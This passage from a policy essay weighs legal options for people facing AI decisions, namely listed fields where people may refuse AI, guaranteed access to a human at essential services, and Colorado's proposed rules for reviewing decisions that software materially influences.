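A law could let people refuse AI only in certain fields. Russia's digital ministry proposed a version of this in March 2026. *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation* (Soloviova, 2026) explains that, under the draft, the government would have listed the cases in which citizens could refuse AI and get the service from a person. On 25 June the ministry removed the provisions on users' rights, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development excluded user right provisions* (2026).

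With a list of services where people can refuse AI, schools and companies know in advance what they have to provide. But governments run many of the services where people most want to refuse AI, such as benefits offices, and may leave those off the list.

The alternative to a list is a general test. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) includes a right to refuse an interaction with AI whenever it could harm human dignity. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposed checklist, would have developers check whether people can switch to a human if they *feel* that their dignity is at risk. If the feeling of the pupil with the AI tutor is enough, almost anyone could refuse almost anything, and the right becomes nearly general. If the harm has to be real, someone must judge whether an AI maths lesson is undignified,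 and schools would probably disagree.

A list of fields seems better than either test, provided that lawmakers choose the fields for the right reason. According to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Blueprint for AI Bill of Rights*, the Blueprint recommended that a human consider any high-risk decision in criminal justice, employment, education or health before an organisation makes it. Those fields are sensible choices for human review because decisions in them can do a lot of damage. A list for refusal should concentrate on places where people spend a long time with AI and can't easily leave, such as schools, care homes and prisons. It might not need to include banks, although a list for human review would.

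### A human channel for essential services

Another possibility is to guarantee that people can reach a human at any essential service. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* also includes a right to human assistance when an organisation uses AI to deal with people, particularly in public services. Spain's customer service law provides a similar guarantee for telephone calls.

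A law that requires companies to let customers reach a person avoids most of the trouble over defining AI. An inspector can ring a water company and time how long it takes to get through to someone, without deciding whether the company's billing software counts as AI. A phone line staffed by people also helps customers who can't use a website, whatever software the company runs.

The cost falls on everyone who uses the service or pays taxes for it. That seems fair for water, benefits and basic banking, because almost everybody needs them and anybody might need help. It is harder to justify for a film service. Speed also matters in some cases. The White House wanted immediate human help when a time-critical system fails, and a customer whose bank has wrongly frozen her account on the day her rent is due can't wait three months for a review.

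Access to a person is of little use if that person can only repeat what is on the screen. Lawmakers could require companies to let front-line staff fix ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong address or a duplicate bill, and pass anything harder to a reviewer. Even then, access to a person would not satisfy a patient who wants AI kept out of her diagnosis, or a pupil who wants a human teacher.

### Review of decisions that AI strongly shapes

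Lawmakers could also extend review to decisions that a human makes with a lot of help from software. Colorado's new law covers decisions that software "materially influenced", and in August 2026 the state published proposed rules on how the law would work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to many of them in *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026), which shows the drawbacks of a stronger right to review.

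The state offered two possible tests of influence. One covers software that had more than a trifling effect on the decision, and the other covers only software that was a substantial factor in it. Either would probably protect the 118 people whom the invented lender's clerk refused after 20 seconds. The tests differ over a loan officer who studies a file for an hour and then glances at the score. The broader test might cover her decision, although she would have made the same one without the score. Crenshaw prefers the narrower test for that reason, which is reasonable if the lender has to prove what the officer did.

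The proposed rules also respond to the complaint that review comes too late. Where possible, an organisation would have to suspend an unfavourable decision until the review is over, which could take up to 45 days. This would help a tenant whose landlord has declined to renew her lease, because she could stay in her home during the review. It would not help the borrower, who would still have no loan while the refusal was suspended. Crenshaw objects to the delay, which does burden the landlord and any new tenant waiting to move in.

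The rules would protect the reviewer from retaliation, and the reviewer could not be a subordinate of the person who made the original decision. Crenshaw argues that small firms have too few staff for this. That is true of a firm with an owner and one employee, where nobody independent can review the owner's decisions. Colorado could let such firms use an outside reviewer and keep the requirement for large lenders.

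Reviewers also could not use automated decision-making tools. A total ban seems excessive if it stops reviewers from using them to search a long file, but a reviewer who runs the same model again to get its assessment has done little review.

One proposed rule treats a complete reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful. Crenshaw worries that regulators will then assume a reviewer who upholds a decision did not review it properly. This worry is justified because some refusals are correct. A few reversals also prove little about the other cases, as the invented example of the lender's clerk shows.

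A stronger right to review still leaves out people who never ask for one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a possible remedy, in which the software passes its least confident decisions to a person, who may be able to take other information into account. If the lender's software sent its 50 least certain refusals to a loan officer each month, those applicants would get a human decision without having to know they needed one. But the software can also be wrong when its confidence is high. An applicant whose file contains someone else's court judgment may look like an obvious refusal, so a loan officer would see her case only if she complained.
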